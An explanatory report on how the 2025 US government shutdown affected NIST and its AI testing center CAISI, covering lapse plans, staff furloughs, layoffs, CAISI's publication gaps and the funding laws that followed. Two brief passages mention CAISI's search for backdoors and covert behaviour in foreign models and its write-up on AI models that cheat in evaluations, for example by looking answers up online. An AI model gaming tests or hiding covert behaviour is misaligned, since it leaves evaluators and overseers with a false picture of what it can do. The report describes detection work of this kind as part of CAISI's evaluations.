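# The October–November 2025 federal shutdown and its effect on NIST and CAISI

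## How the shutdown began and why it reached NIST

The United States federal government shutdown ran from October 1 to November 12, 2025. During that time, Congress had provided no current funding for the agencies that depend on its annual spending bills, which is formally called a lapse in appropriations. One of those agencies was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal unit that tests AI models. The day before the lapse, Friedman (2025) reported in *Shutdown plans* that the Commerce Department planned to keep 1,183 of NIST's 3,426 staff at work, about a third. CAISI lost its annual funding along with the rest of NIST, and could continue its work only where the law made an exception or where it had money from another source.

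### From Congress to CAISI

Congress funds most federal agencies through 12 regular appropriations bills, which it should pass each year before the fiscal year begins on October 1. Fiscal year 2026 (FY2026) ran from October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2026. When the bills are late, Congress usually passes a continuing resolution (CR), a stopgap law that funds agencies for a limited time, mostly at the previous year's rate. Funding lapses when an agency has neither a regular appropriation nor a CR.

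NIST spent fiscal year 2025 on stopgap funding. Congress had covered all 12 of that year's appropriations bills with a full-year continuing resolution that largely repeated FY2024 funding levels, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). The resolution expired on September 30, 2025, and no FY2026 bill had replaced it.

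NIST's money comes through the Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) bill, which funds the Commerce Department, including NIST's main research account, Scientific and Technical Research and Services. A NIST budget presentation shows that the agency planned to pay for AI research and testing methods in FY2025 from that account's base funding. The presentation covers NIST's AI work in general, so it does not settle how much of CAISI's own budget came from the account. Because NIST's AI work ordinarily depended on the CJS bill, it could lose funding in the autumn of 2025 even if none of the bargaining concerned AI.

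### CAISI's work and its three names

NIST launched the center as the US AI Safety Institute to help carry out President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate* lists the institute and a consortium of outside organizations among several steps NIST took in response to the order.

The second name dates from June 3, 2025, four months before the shutdown. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick announced plans to turn the institute into CAISI and complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed under the guise of national security. The new center would stay within NIST and be industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems.

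Much of CAISI's job is evaluation. It makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and outside evaluators, and it leads unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security. The June 2025 statement directed it toward "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI also compares American systems with those of adversaries, tracks the adoption of foreign AI, and looks for backdoors and other covert behavior in foreign models. In 2026, for instance, it assessed GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It also works on guidelines and voluntary standards, coordinates with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, and represents American interests abroad.

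The agreements are voluntary, and nothing in the center's list of tasks gives it the power to block a model, so a lapse in its funding would not delay a company's release. But a lapse can deprive the government of the chance to test the model, and the developer of the chance to have CAISI look at it.

The center received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the autumn of 2026, well after the shutdown. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes President Trump's effort to replace "AI" with "SI", which began with a White House action in September 2026. NIST had adopted the new wording by September 30, 2026, when it edited its general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017). There is no clear public date for the center's name change, but Reuters' *US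 AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on October 12. The center's duties barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" for "AI" and without the earlier references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

### What happens when funding lapses

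The Antideficiency Act generally forbids federal agency heads and employees to spend or commit money beyond what Congress has appropriated, so an agency without an appropriation cannot simply keep operating and pay its bills later. The Act also forbids them to accept voluntary services, except in emergencies involving the safety of human life or the protection of property. A NIST scientist therefore cannot lawfully volunteer to work without pay to save an experiment. Violations can bring administrative and criminal penalties.

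The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires every department to keep a lapse plan, which states what work stops, what continues and how many people stay. Commerce must review its plan at least every two years. A September 2025 version governed the shutdown, and its predecessor, the Department of Commerce's *Plan for Orderly Shutdown Due to Lapse of Congressional Appropriations* (2023), shows how such plans work. According to *Federal Government Shutdown Resources* (2025), a guide from APLU, an association of public universities, OMB also told agencies to describe in their 2025 plans what they would do during a lapse of one to five days and what they would change if it lasted longer.

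Under the 2023 plan, the department warns its employees about two business days ahead. Once OMB confirms the lapse, everyone reports for the next scheduled workday, and managers tell each person whether to stay or go home. Those sent home have up to four hours to cancel meetings, secure their files and set out-of-office messages. After that, only people supporting continuing work may use the department's buildings and IT systems, including mobile devices and remote connections. Contracting officers send stop-work orders to contractors whose work cannot continue. The department cancels most travel and brings home employees who are already traveling. It can recall furloughed staff if an excepted task comes up, and furlough retained staff once their excepted task is finished.

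Two kinds of permission allow employees to keep working during a funding lapse. *Excepted* work may legally continue without funding, chiefly to protect life or property, but the people who do it aren't paid until the lapse ends. NIST's 2023 plan kept staff on to run, monitor and maintain its research reactor, because a reactor can't safely be left unattended.

*Exempt* work continues because it draws on money other than the annual appropriation that has lapsed. NIST's semiconductor programs are the standard example, because the CHIPS Act of 2022 gave them their own funding. On the first day of the 2025 lapse, Zhang (2025) reported in *Federal Science on Pause Amid Shutdown* that NIST could keep paying for semiconductor research with CHIPS Act money.

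Employees whose work fits neither description go on furlough, a temporary status without work or pay. Most of NIST's research staff were furloughed. According to Axios' *What the government shutdown means for tech* (2025), the 2025 plan stopped most of the agency's research, as the 2023 plan would have done.

Protecting life and property is the best-known ground for excepted work, but the 2023 plan recognizes others. Work may continue without an appropriation if a law expressly authorizes it or implies that it must, as with the financial work needed to pay bills the department incurred before the lapse. Work that the President needs for constitutional duties may also continue, and at NIST the department put American representation in international standards organizations under that heading. Of the 8,301 employees the department expected to retain in 2023, 6,390 were to stay to protect life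 and property, and another 1,256 were paid from other funds.

According to the line about CAISI that Axios quoted from the 2025 plan, certain activities "funded through means other than annual appropriations may continue". That is the language of exempt work, whereas the 2023 plan had excepted certain NIST programs that protect national security. On the 2025 wording, whether a CAISI tester could keep working depended on which account paid for the test, even if the test was for biological weapons risk.

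Back pay has been more certain since 2019, when a federal law provided that both furloughed and excepted employees would be paid for a lapse after it ends, although the Congressional Research Service notes that they must still wait for Congress to enact the appropriations that end it. A long furlough also brings some formal rights. The Department of Commerce (2025) explained in a standard furlough letter from the end of October which employees could appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' employment cases.

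### The dispute in Congress

By September 30 the FY2026 CJS bill was still far from becoming law. The House Appropriations Committee had approved its versions of all 12 appropriations bills, including CJS. In the Senate, the CJS bill had faltered over the summer after Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, opposed it. The Senate passed the agriculture, legislative branch, and military construction and veterans bills but left out CJS. NIST's funding for October therefore depended on a CR.

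House Republican leaders introduced a stopgap funding bill on September 16 that would have funded agencies under all 12 annual appropriations bills through November 21. The House passed it on September 19 by 217 votes to 212. In the Senate it needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats.

Democrats wanted the bill to extend tax credits for people who buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. Congress had expanded the credits in 2021 and later extended the expansion through the end of 2025. Democrats argued that letting it expire would raise premiums for the people who relied on it. They also had reason to doubt that a spending deal would hold. In July Republicans had canceled $9 billion that Congress had approved for foreign aid and public broadcasting, and the administration had then moved to cancel almost $5 billion more in foreign aid on its own.

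Republicans answered that a stopgap should carry no conditions. Their bill would keep agencies open on existing terms for about seven weeks while Congress finished the regular spending bills, and the parties could debate insurance separately. President Trump said he would not negotiate with Democratic leaders until the government reopened. Each party could say the other was holding up funding, because Republicans had a bill that would reopen every agency and Democrats had enough votes to block it until Republicans dealt with the insurance credits.

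Some senators broke with their parties. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, voted for the Republican bill from the start, and Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, opposed it on September 30. A rival Democratic plan also failed on September 19 and again on September 30.

The House bill failed 14 times in the Senate. According to the Congressional Research Service, two of those were votes on passage, held on September 19 and September 30, before funding lapsed. The other 12 were procedural votes on whether to take up the bill, held between October 1 and November 4.

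Some agencies publicly took a side over the shutdown. In a notice on its website, *Plan for Orderly Shutdown Due to Lapse of Congressional Appropriations* (2025), the Department of Commerce blamed a "Democrat-led shutdown" and listed what had stopped, including GDP reports, census data and fisheries surveys. The list did not include NIST, although the department sent most of the agency's staff home under its shutdown plan.

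The deadlock broke on the night of Sunday, November 9, when the Senate voted 60 to 40 to take up the House bill with a new text. The new version provided full-year funding under three of the 12 bills and a CR for the other nine, including the CJS bill. Democrats did not get their extension of the tax credits, but the agreement included a promise of a vote on it in December. The Senate passed the amended bill the next day, again 60 to 40. The House passed it 222 to 209 on November 12, and President Trump signed it later that day.

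The shutdown lasted 42 or 43 days, depending on whether November 12 is counted. The Congressional Research Service counts 42, from October 1 through November 11, because the new law supplied funding from November 12 onward. The more common figure of 43 includes November 12, when agencies were still waiting for the House vote and the president's signature. Under the department's usual procedure, furloughed employees return on their next scheduled workday after funding resumes, which for most of NIST would have been Thursday, November 13.

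## What the Commerce Department's plan said would stop

The Commerce Department's lapse plan is dated September 29, 2025, two days before NIST's funding ran out. Officials wrote it without knowing that the lapse would last six weeks.

### NIST's staff numbers

Friedman reported that 2,243 NIST employees would go home and 34.5% of the agency's staff would stay. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Government Shutdown to Slash Federal Cybersecurity Staff* (2025) gives the retained share as 34%.

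The share of employees each agency planned to keep varied widely across the department. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, planned to keep 336 of its 445 employees, while the International Trade Administration planned to keep 60 of 1,271, according to the law firm Wiley's *Day 7 of the Government Shutdown* (2025). About 81% of all Commerce staff, or 34,711 people, faced furlough, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chips, Export Control Programs Continue as Government Shutters* (2025). That total is probably too high. The department's 2023 table listed almost all of the Patent and Trademark Office's 13,384 employees as due to be furloughed, but with a note that the office would run at full strength while its fee income lasted. The department expected the patent office to stay open in 2025 too.

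The share of NIST staff that the Department of Commerce planned to retain during a shutdown had nearly doubled since 2021, when it was less than one in five.

| Lapse plan | NIST staff before the lapse | Exempt (paid from other money) | Excepted | Total kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 3,381 | 137 | 489 | 626 | 18.5% |
| September 2023 | 3,381 | 267 | 489 | 756 | 22.4% |
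| September 2025 | 3,426 | not reported | not reported | 1,183 | 34.5% |

The headcounts for 2021 and 2023 are identical, as is each part of the excepted total: 413 people to protect life and property, 41 for the President's constitutional duties and 35 for work that the law implies must continue. Two separate counts are unlikely to have produced the same four numbers, so the department probably reused the old figures. Only the exempt group grew, by 130 people, once NIST had CHIPS Act money.

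In 2025 NIST planned to keep 427 more people working during a shutdown than in 2023. Press reports of the plan give the total but don't split it between excepted and exempt staff, so the reason for the increase is uncertain. Semiconductor hiring could explain some of it. The Department of Commerce said in a footnote to its 2023 table that it expected CHIPS Act money to bring in up to 255 more NIST employees by the end of fiscal year 2024. If all of them had arrived and stayed, and nothing else had changed, NIST would have kept 1,011 people, still 172 short of the 2025 figure. Axios also reported that many of the CHIPS office's employees lost their jobs earlier in 2025. NIST had therefore either found other outside money or classed more of its work as excepted.

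The starting figure of 3,426 is also uncertain. APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) reports that NIST lost 15% of its staff after January 2025, and the 2021 and 2023 plans used headcounts taken one to three months before the plans came out. If the department again used a summer count, the 2,243 included some people who had already left by October 1.

### The sentence on CAISI

The plan's line about CAISI, as quoted by Axios, says "certain activities" "may continue" if they have money from outside the annual appropriation. The center's other work would stop unless it qualified on some other ground. The line permits the separately funded work to continue but does not require it.

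The "certain activities" in the line could include any of CAISI's duties, which range from testing models for biological weapons risk to representing American interests abroad. The line gives no staff numbers, so it could cover most of the center or a single project. Neither the line nor the press coverage identifies the funding.

Other parts of the department's plans suggest one possibility, that the money was a carried-over balance. Congress lets agencies spend some appropriations over several years or with no deadline, and whatever is left on September 30 remains usable in the new fiscal year. The department's inspector general planned in 2023 to use such funds to keep audits going.

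Another possibility is payment from other agencies. The NIST chapter of the 2023 plan let programs continue if outside fees or agreements with other agencies paid for them, and gave disaster investigations as an example. CAISI already works with several security agencies, so such an agreement is plausible. But in a government-wide lapse, the paying agency might have had to stop too. The department recognized this problem for the National Technical Information Service, a Commerce bureau that does paid work for other agencies. The bureau could stay open on its own funds, but each project would continue only if the agency that ordered it thought it should.

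The department counts employees as exempt when money other than the annual appropriation pays their salaries. If another agency had bought the computing time for a CAISI evaluation but NIST's annual appropriation paid the tester's salary, the tester would not have been exempt. The 2023 plan offered a partial way around this by letting NIST keep support staff whose absence would "prevent or significantly damage" work that had its own funding. The department wrote that rule for people such as security, IT and contracts staff, but a manager might have argued that it covered the tester as well.

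CAISI's security testing might also have qualified as excepted work, however it was funded. The Department of Commerce said on its 2025 shutdown page that critical national security functions would "remain operational", but it did not list them.

The department was more specific about other programs. The same plan said the Census Bureau would use "carryover balances" to pay for work that included printing and shipping for the 2026 Census Test and opening regional offices. The Census Project's *Commerce Department Shares Government Shutdown Plans for Census Bureau* (2025) quotes the plan at length.

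NIST's semiconductor offices are a closer comparison, because they were in the same agency as CAISI. The 2023 plan gave each of the two offices its own entry, which described its work and cited the laws that authorized and funded its program. One office helps companies pay for chip factories and equipment. The other oversees research, including a national semiconductor technology center and a program on advanced packaging, the methods used to connect and enclose finished chips. CHIPS Act money kept the semiconductor offices open under both plans. A company waiting for a chip grant could therefore expect staff to be working in October, but an AI developer waiting for CAISI to test a model could not tell whether CAISI's staff would be.

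Such a developer would have found little help on NIST's website. In a banner posted during the lapse, NIST said that most of the site would not be updated, and gave three examples of programs whose pages staff would maintain: laboratory accreditation, CHIPS and the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalog of software flaws. CAISI was not among the examples. NIST also described CHIPS as "excepted" in the banner, although the department's plan treated it as exempt, so official usage was inconsistent.

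### Furlough letters and contracts in a long lapse

The department issued furloughs for no more than 30 days at a time. The first period began on October 1 and ended on October 30, when the U.S. Department of Commerce (2025) issued a new standard letter, effective October 31 and valid until November 29. A longer lapse would have required a third letter. In the October 30 letter, the department attributed the furlough to a "sudden emergency", which allowed it to skip the usual 30 days' notice. It also canceled any paid leave that employees had arranged for the period.

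On October 31 the department's acting chief human capital officer wrote a second letter, for employees who were falling behind on their bills. *Notice to Creditors* (Taylor, 2025) certified that Commerce employees were on emergency furlough because the department had no appropriation. Both letters applied across the department, so they confirm that the furlough continued into November but don't show how many NIST employees it still covered.

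In a notice to contract holders, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2025) said work under existing contracts could continue until the contractor needed new technical direction from the government. The department expected that service contracts could run for up to two weeks on instructions given before the lapse, after which it might have to order the work to stop. Contracts for supplies, including subscriptions and licenses, could continue unless the department told the supplier otherwise.

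That notice covered eight Commerce offices that share a procurement service, but not NIST. NIST's contractors had to rely on general guidance for all bureaus, such as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *DOC Contracts and Grants Guidance During a Lapse in Appropriations* (2025). That guidance took effect on October 27 and referred specific questions to each bureau's contracting office. In an undated notice, possibly about an earlier shutdown, NIST told its contractors that work had generally continued if it already had funding and needed neither government facilities nor active supervision by federal staff. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Contract and Grants Guidance during a Lapse in Appropriations* (2025), from February, applied much the same test to grants.

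Two weeks is therefore only a rough guide to how long NIST's service contractors could have kept working. If that estimate was right, their work began to stall around October 15, four weeks before the shutdown ended. A contractor running AI tests to a specification approved in September might have finished them, but one who needed a CAISI employee to choose the next model would have had to stop much sooner.

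### An estimate of the lost time

The planned numbers allow a rough estimate of how much working time the furlough cost NIST. This is the author's arithmetic, not an official figure. From October 1 to November 12 there were 31 weekdays, two of which were federal holidays, leaving 29 working days:

2,243 people × 29 days = 65,047 staff-days

At 260 days each, that comes to about 250 staff-years, or roughly 7% of the time that 3,426 employees would supply in a year.

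The calculation assumes that the planned numbers held throughout, but they may not have, since the department could recall or furlough people as its needs changed. Every 100 fewer people on furlough for the whole period would lower the total by 2,900 staff-days. The total also does not subtract the few hours that furloughed staff spent closing down their work on October 1, which would lower it by at most about 1,100 staff-days.

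Staff-days of absence could overstate the damage to research, because employees could make up some of the work after they returned. They could also understate it, because many of the 1,183 people NIST kept were not doing their normal jobs. Excepted staff stayed mainly to keep equipment, buildings and essential services safe. Staff-days can't be calculated for CAISI because the plan gives no headcount for the center.

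The plan was written on September 29, so it also leaves out decisions that officials made later. The White House had told agencies in late September to consider permanent layoffs, but Zhang found no mention of them in any science agency's updated plan. By mid-October NIST had dismissed some employees, although a judge had temporarily blocked the firings, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The plan doesn't show whether anyone at CAISI used the permission to keep working, or whether the center tested any models during those six weeks.

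## What the record shows about work and jobs

None of CAISI's dated publications falls within the shutdown. The center published an evaluation of Chinese AI models on September 30, 2025, the day before funding lapsed, and its next new work dates from November 28 at the earliest, 16 days after the shutdown ended. CAISI may have stopped testing in between, or it may have continued with outside money and published nothing.

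### CAISI's publications before and after the lapse

The September 30 evaluation covered three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to NIST's page *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the evaluation responded to the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to study leading Chinese models and publish evaluations of them. CAISI compared the DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some of which it had built with universities and other federal agencies. NIST updated the page on November 20, a week after most of its staff were due back, but did not say what it had changed.

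Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, while the government was closed. It was the next Chinese model on which CAISI published an evaluation, and it is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* dates the testing only to "November 2025" and the publication to December 12, so CAISI could have started testing in the last week of the shutdown or after it.

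| Date | CAISI item |
|---|---|
| September 25, 2025 | Notice about security testing with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| September 30 | Evaluation of DeepSeek models |
| **October 1 to November 12** | **No dated item** |
| November 20 | Update to the DeepSeek page |
| November 28 | Write-up on AI models that cheat in tests (updated December 2) |
| December (exact day unclear) | International meeting in San Diego |
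| December 12 | Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking |
| January 8, 2026 | Formal request for comments on the security of AI agents |
| January 9 | Update to the Kimi page |
| January 12 | Announcement of the request for comments |

NIST may have published the write-up on cheating in December. It created the page on November 28, but a later post on its *CAISI Research Blog* gives December as the publication month. The request for comments appears twice because NIST published the formal notice, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), four days before the announcement, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*. CAISI hosted members of an international network on AI measurement in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. On February 13, NIST said that CAISI had "recently released" draft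 guidance on automated benchmark tests. The draft may date from January.

One blog post, *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* by Keller, Steed and Bergman, has no date. It lists open questions about how to measure AI systems and probably came out between November 28 and January 12. The post sits above the cheating write-up on the center's blog, which seems to run from newest to oldest, and below the January request on the center's NIST news list. But the news list leaves out the Kimi evaluation, so it is not a complete record of what CAISI published.

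### Testing that leaves no public trace

CAISI could have kept testing during the shutdown without publishing anything. NIST had warned visitors that it would not update most of its website during the lapse. A CAISI tester with outside funding might have finished an evaluation in October but had to wait until mid-November to post it. Publication can lag behind testing even in normal times. In 2026, NIST published CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 nine days after CAISI finished it.

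Some of CAISI's testing never appears in a CAISI report. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes security research that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute did on the two companies' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic described the resulting fixes on their own blogs. If CAISI did similar work in October, outsiders would know only if CAISI or a company disclosed it.

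Long gaps between publications were also normal for CAISI. Its news list shows at most one piece of technical work in the just over 16 weeks between the center's renaming in June 2025 and September 25, when the government was open throughout. Six weeks without a publication would not have been unusual that year, even with full funding.

The write-up on cheating is weak evidence of when CAISI did its work. To produce it, CAISI built an AI tool that searched records of its past evaluations for cases where a model had exploited a loophole, such as by looking up the answers online. NIST staff had only 11 working days from the reopening through November 28. CAISI had probably done part of this work earlier, but it could have done so in September as easily as in October.

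### How long the Kimi evaluation took

CAISI published its Kimi evaluation 36 days after Moonshot released the model. The closest comparison is with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out 31 days later, on July 17.

Kimi took 36 days, five more than GLM-5.2, and the government was closed for the first week of that time. Counting from November 13, when most furloughed staff were due back, Kimi took 29 days, slightly less than GLM-5.2, so the shutdown might explain the difference.

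The shutdown may not have delayed the Kimi report at all. In the report, CAISI compared Kimi's downloads one month after its release with those of two other models at the same age. Even without a shutdown, CAISI could not have had Kimi's figure before about December 6, and it published the report six days later. But CAISI may have added the comparison only because the report was already running late.

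The other intervals vary too much to settle the matter:

- **Kimi K3.** CAISI published seven days after the model's release on July 16, 2026. But as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains, this was a preliminary study of cyber skills alone, and CAISI shared the work with the British institute.
- **DeepSeek V4 Pro.** CAISI tested the model in April 2026 and published on May 1, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). At most a month passed between the start of testing and publication.
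- **DeepSeek R1.** This was one of the three models in the September 2025 evaluation. It had been available since January, so CAISI's results came about eight months after its release, although the AI Action Plan had asked for such evaluations only in July.

These evaluations differed in scope, partners and how much CAISI could reuse from earlier work. For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI reused methods from the DeepSeek evaluation, which probably saved time, but it also expanded its set of questions about Chinese censorship, which would have added time. Only one of the models came out during the shutdown. To isolate the shutdown's effect, an outsider would need something like CAISI's dated test logs for October and November.

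### Layoffs at Commerce and NIST

Furloughed employees could expect to return, but the administration also used the shutdown to begin reductions in force (RIFs), the government's term for permanent layoffs. Zhang reported that OMB, in its September memo, told agencies to consider RIFs in programs that had no other funding and were "not consistent with the president's priorities". CAISI was an unlikely target under those criteria because it had work to do under the president's AI plan. Two public-sector unions sued on September 30, before the lapse began.

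The White House announced the first layoffs on Friday, October 10. In a court filing that day, the administration reported about 315 layoff notices at the Commerce Department, though AIP cautioned in *The Week of Oct 13, 2025* (2025) that the list might be incomplete. Roll Call's *Over 4K federal workers hit with shutdown-related layoffs so far* (2025) quotes a senior official as saying that the figures were "just a snapshot in time" and reports that the official said more layoffs were coming.

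A week later, Axios found a figure of about 600 in an OMB filing, while a Commerce official put the total closer to 440 and could not explain the difference. The lower number is better supported. In *Supplemental Declaration of Crystal Taylor* (Taylor, 2025), the department's acting human resources chief swore on October 20 that 281 people had received specific notices, which told them that their jobs would end in 60 days. Another 159 had received general notices, which warned only that they might lose their jobs, bringing the total to 440.

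The figure of 600 may have included layoffs the department had planned but not yet announced to staff. Shutt's *Trump tried to lay off more than 2,000 Interior staff* described it as part of the agencies' layoff plans. The article also gave a new Commerce total of 102, but Taylor's declaration lists 102 as the number of people affected at the Census Bureau alone.

Because the notice period was 60 days, even an employee who received a specific RIF notice on October 1 would have kept the job until November 30. The RIFs therefore could not have removed anyone who received a notice during the shutdown before it ended on November 12, and most of their colleagues at NIST were on furlough anyway.

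NIST had a small share of the layoffs, fewer than 40 according to Axios's sources. They were in the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps smaller manufacturers with technology and cybersecurity, and the Baldrige program, which promotes good management. The president's budget request had already proposed eliminating both programs. None of these accounts mentions a layoff at CAISI, but the department published no breakdown for NIST, so one cannot be ruled out.

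The MEP cuts were part of a dispute that began well before October. According to a senators' letter reposted by Capitol Releases, the administration began withholding money from the program's centers on April 1. The senators also cited reports that every MEP employee had received either a RIF notice or a notice of possible separation. IndustryWeek's *Trump Administration Plans to Defund MEPs Next Year, Ignoring Congress' Allocation* reports that on October 10, the day the White House announced the layoffs, NIST's acting director wrote that the agency would end the program because it did not fit Secretary Lutnick's priorities. Twenty-nine senators backed the senators' letter, and they warned that 65,000 manufacturers could lose services after December 31, according to the Office of Senator Baldwin's *Senator Baldwin Demands Answers from Trump Admin* (2025). NIST later handed most of Baldrige's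 operations to two private organizations.

### The court order

On October 15, Judge Susan Illston of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked shutdown layoffs, and two days later she widened the order. *Trump Proceeds With Some Shutdown Layoffs After Court Freeze* (Purifoy, 2025) reports that it protected only workers represented by the unions in the case, which by then included five national unions. Illston said at a hearing that she did not think any layoffs should be happening, but the government went ahead with hundreds that it considered outside the order.

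The judge's order probably did not cover NIST's layoffs, although Axios had reported that the judge blocked firings there and at two other Commerce agencies. In her declaration, Taylor named only two bureaus that had issued notices and had employees represented by those unions: the Census Bureau and the Minority Business Development Agency. They accounted for 131 of the department's notices, which leaves roughly 300 without the order's protection. The department later posted a page titled *Notice of Court order Staying Effective Date*, whose heading adds the patent office but does not mention NIST. Congress reversed the shutdown layoffs in the law that reopened the government.

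### The AI Action Plan and the October 21 deadline

The people who told Axios about the NIST layoffs also said the cuts at Commerce endangered the AI Action Plan. They feared the department would lose experienced staff it needed to carry out the president's orders, and one industry source expected contractors to permanently replace technical employees. All of them spoke anonymously. Earlier in the shutdown, a spokesperson for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had told Axios that the office was "continuing to execute" the plan.

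These statements can both be true, because the spokesperson was talking about the White House office before the layoffs and the anonymous sources were talking about Commerce after them. Neither side identified a CAISI project that had stopped or continued.

The layoffs the sources described give only limited support to their warning. A trade association president argued that small manufacturers cannot use AI without modern equipment and trained workers. That is a reason to worry about the MEP cuts, but it has little to do with testing models. The job losses at the Bureau of Industry and Security were closer to the plan's concerns. They included staff who dealt with Silicon Valley and answered companies' questions about complying with export rules.

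In an executive order of July 23, President Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until October 21, to set up a program promoting exports of American AI. Groups of companies would offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and the government would help finance the packages it selected. Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025) warned on October 10 that the shutdown could delay the timetable. A technology executive quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *How AI Developments Could Shake Out After Shutdown* doubted that the department would meet the deadline.

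The department met the deadline, but only in a narrow sense. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* records that the department's International Trade Administration announced the program's launch on October 21. Companies got a website and a list of questions about how the program should work, which was less than they had expected. They could not yet apply, although the order also required a public call for proposals. The trade agency published the formal version of the questions a week later in the Federal Register (2025), with comments due by November 28, and described the program in that notice as already "established".

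It is unclear whether the shutdown caused the thin launch. Trade officials told Axios (*Trump's AI exports program stumbles out of the gate*, 2025) that companies had wanted to give their views first, and that the industries were complex enough to call for care. Industry sources instead said the administration often announced policies before working out the details. A staff shortage could also have contributed, since the trade agency had planned to send almost everyone home.

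A Commerce bureau with about 5% of its staff working published on AI during the shutdown, so furloughs alone did not make it impossible for CAISI to publish. However, the export program had a fixed date and the president's backing, while NIST mentions no deadline in its accounts of the DeepSeek and Kimi evaluations.

Evidence of disruption is firmer outside NIST. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025), citing an unnamed source, reported that the shutdown had postponed an AI event where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was due to speak. In Nextgov/FCW's *Shutdown could delay Congress 'getting serious' about AI policy*, a software industry lobbyist said the shutdown had interrupted efforts to bring AI into government operations, but the article names no NIST project.

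### Staff NIST had already lost

The October layoffs were small compared with NIST's other losses in 2025. The agency shed more than 700 positions in the year after President Trump took office, mainly through resignations and deferred departures, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). That is more than 17 times the number of layoffs that sources reported at NIST during the shutdown. The Information Technology Laboratory lost about 89 people, almost a quarter of its staff, leaving 289.

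Axios reported at the start of the shutdown that many of CAISI's employees had also been let go earlier in the year. A smaller staff could have slowed the center's work in November and December even without the shutdown.

Kevin Stine, who directs the Information Technology Laboratory, said the losses had forced the lab to focus on fewer tasks. He said critical emerging technologies and the administration's priorities would come first, and promised to "adequately resource" them. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models seem to fit both categories.

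## The laws that restored funding and what they left unsettled

Congress restored NIST's funding in two steps. The first law, signed on November 12, 2025, reopened the agency at the previous year's rate until January 30, 2026. The second, signed on January 23, funded it for the rest of the fiscal year. Neither law raised the $10 million a year that NIST could spend on CAISI. By December 2026 NIST was again on stopgap funding, which was due to run out on December 11.

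### NIST under the stopgap

The first law, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-37* (2025), gave full-year funding to agriculture, the legislative branch, and military construction and veterans' programs. Agencies under the other nine appropriations bills, including the Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) bill, got a continuing resolution (CR) that let them spend at the "rate for operations" of fiscal year 2025.

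For NIST that was an annual rate of about $1.16 billion. The agency had received $1.46 billion in FY2024, and the difference was earmarks, money Congress directs to named outside projects. NIST's own research budget was $857.2 million in both years.

Under a CR, an agency does not get the whole year's money at once. The Congressional Research Service explains that the amount available can be estimated by taking the annual sum in proportion to the days covered. Congress backdated this CR to October 1, so it covered 122 days in all:

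$857.2 million × 122 ÷ 365 ≈ $287 million for NIST's research

NIST lost six weeks of most employees' work, but the backdated appropriation still covered those weeks. Back pay came out of that appropriation, so the furlough saved nothing on salaries.

The CR also included the usual ban on starting or resuming any project that had no funding in FY2025, and it required agencies to take "only the most limited funding action" needed to continue existing projects. The effect on CAISI depended on what counted as a new project. The center had tested models and worked with developers in FY2025, so testing another Chinese model was probably a continuation, but a new testing program would have been harder to justify. CAISI published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking on December 12, while the CR was in force.

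Congress often writes exceptions, known as anomalies, into a CR. The Congressional Research Service lists CJS anomalies for bodies such as the Marshals Service, the Parole Commission and NASA, but none for NIST or any other part of the Commerce Department.

All agencies could spend faster than the normal rate if necessary to avoid furloughs, but only after cutting or postponing other administrative costs. Without a new law, this would not have prevented another lapse at NIST on January 31, only 11 weeks after its staff came back.

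### The dispute over back pay

The 2019 back-pay law provides that furloughed employees "shall be paid for the period of the lapse", but makes this "subject to the enactment of appropriations Acts ending the lapse". In early October 2025, a draft memo from the White House budget office argued that this condition left furloughed workers with no automatic right to back pay, so Congress would have to provide the money specifically.

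Under the more common reading, the condition only set the timing, so employees would be paid once any law reopened their agency. The narrower reading fits poorly with the words "shall be paid", which apply to both furloughed and excepted employees.

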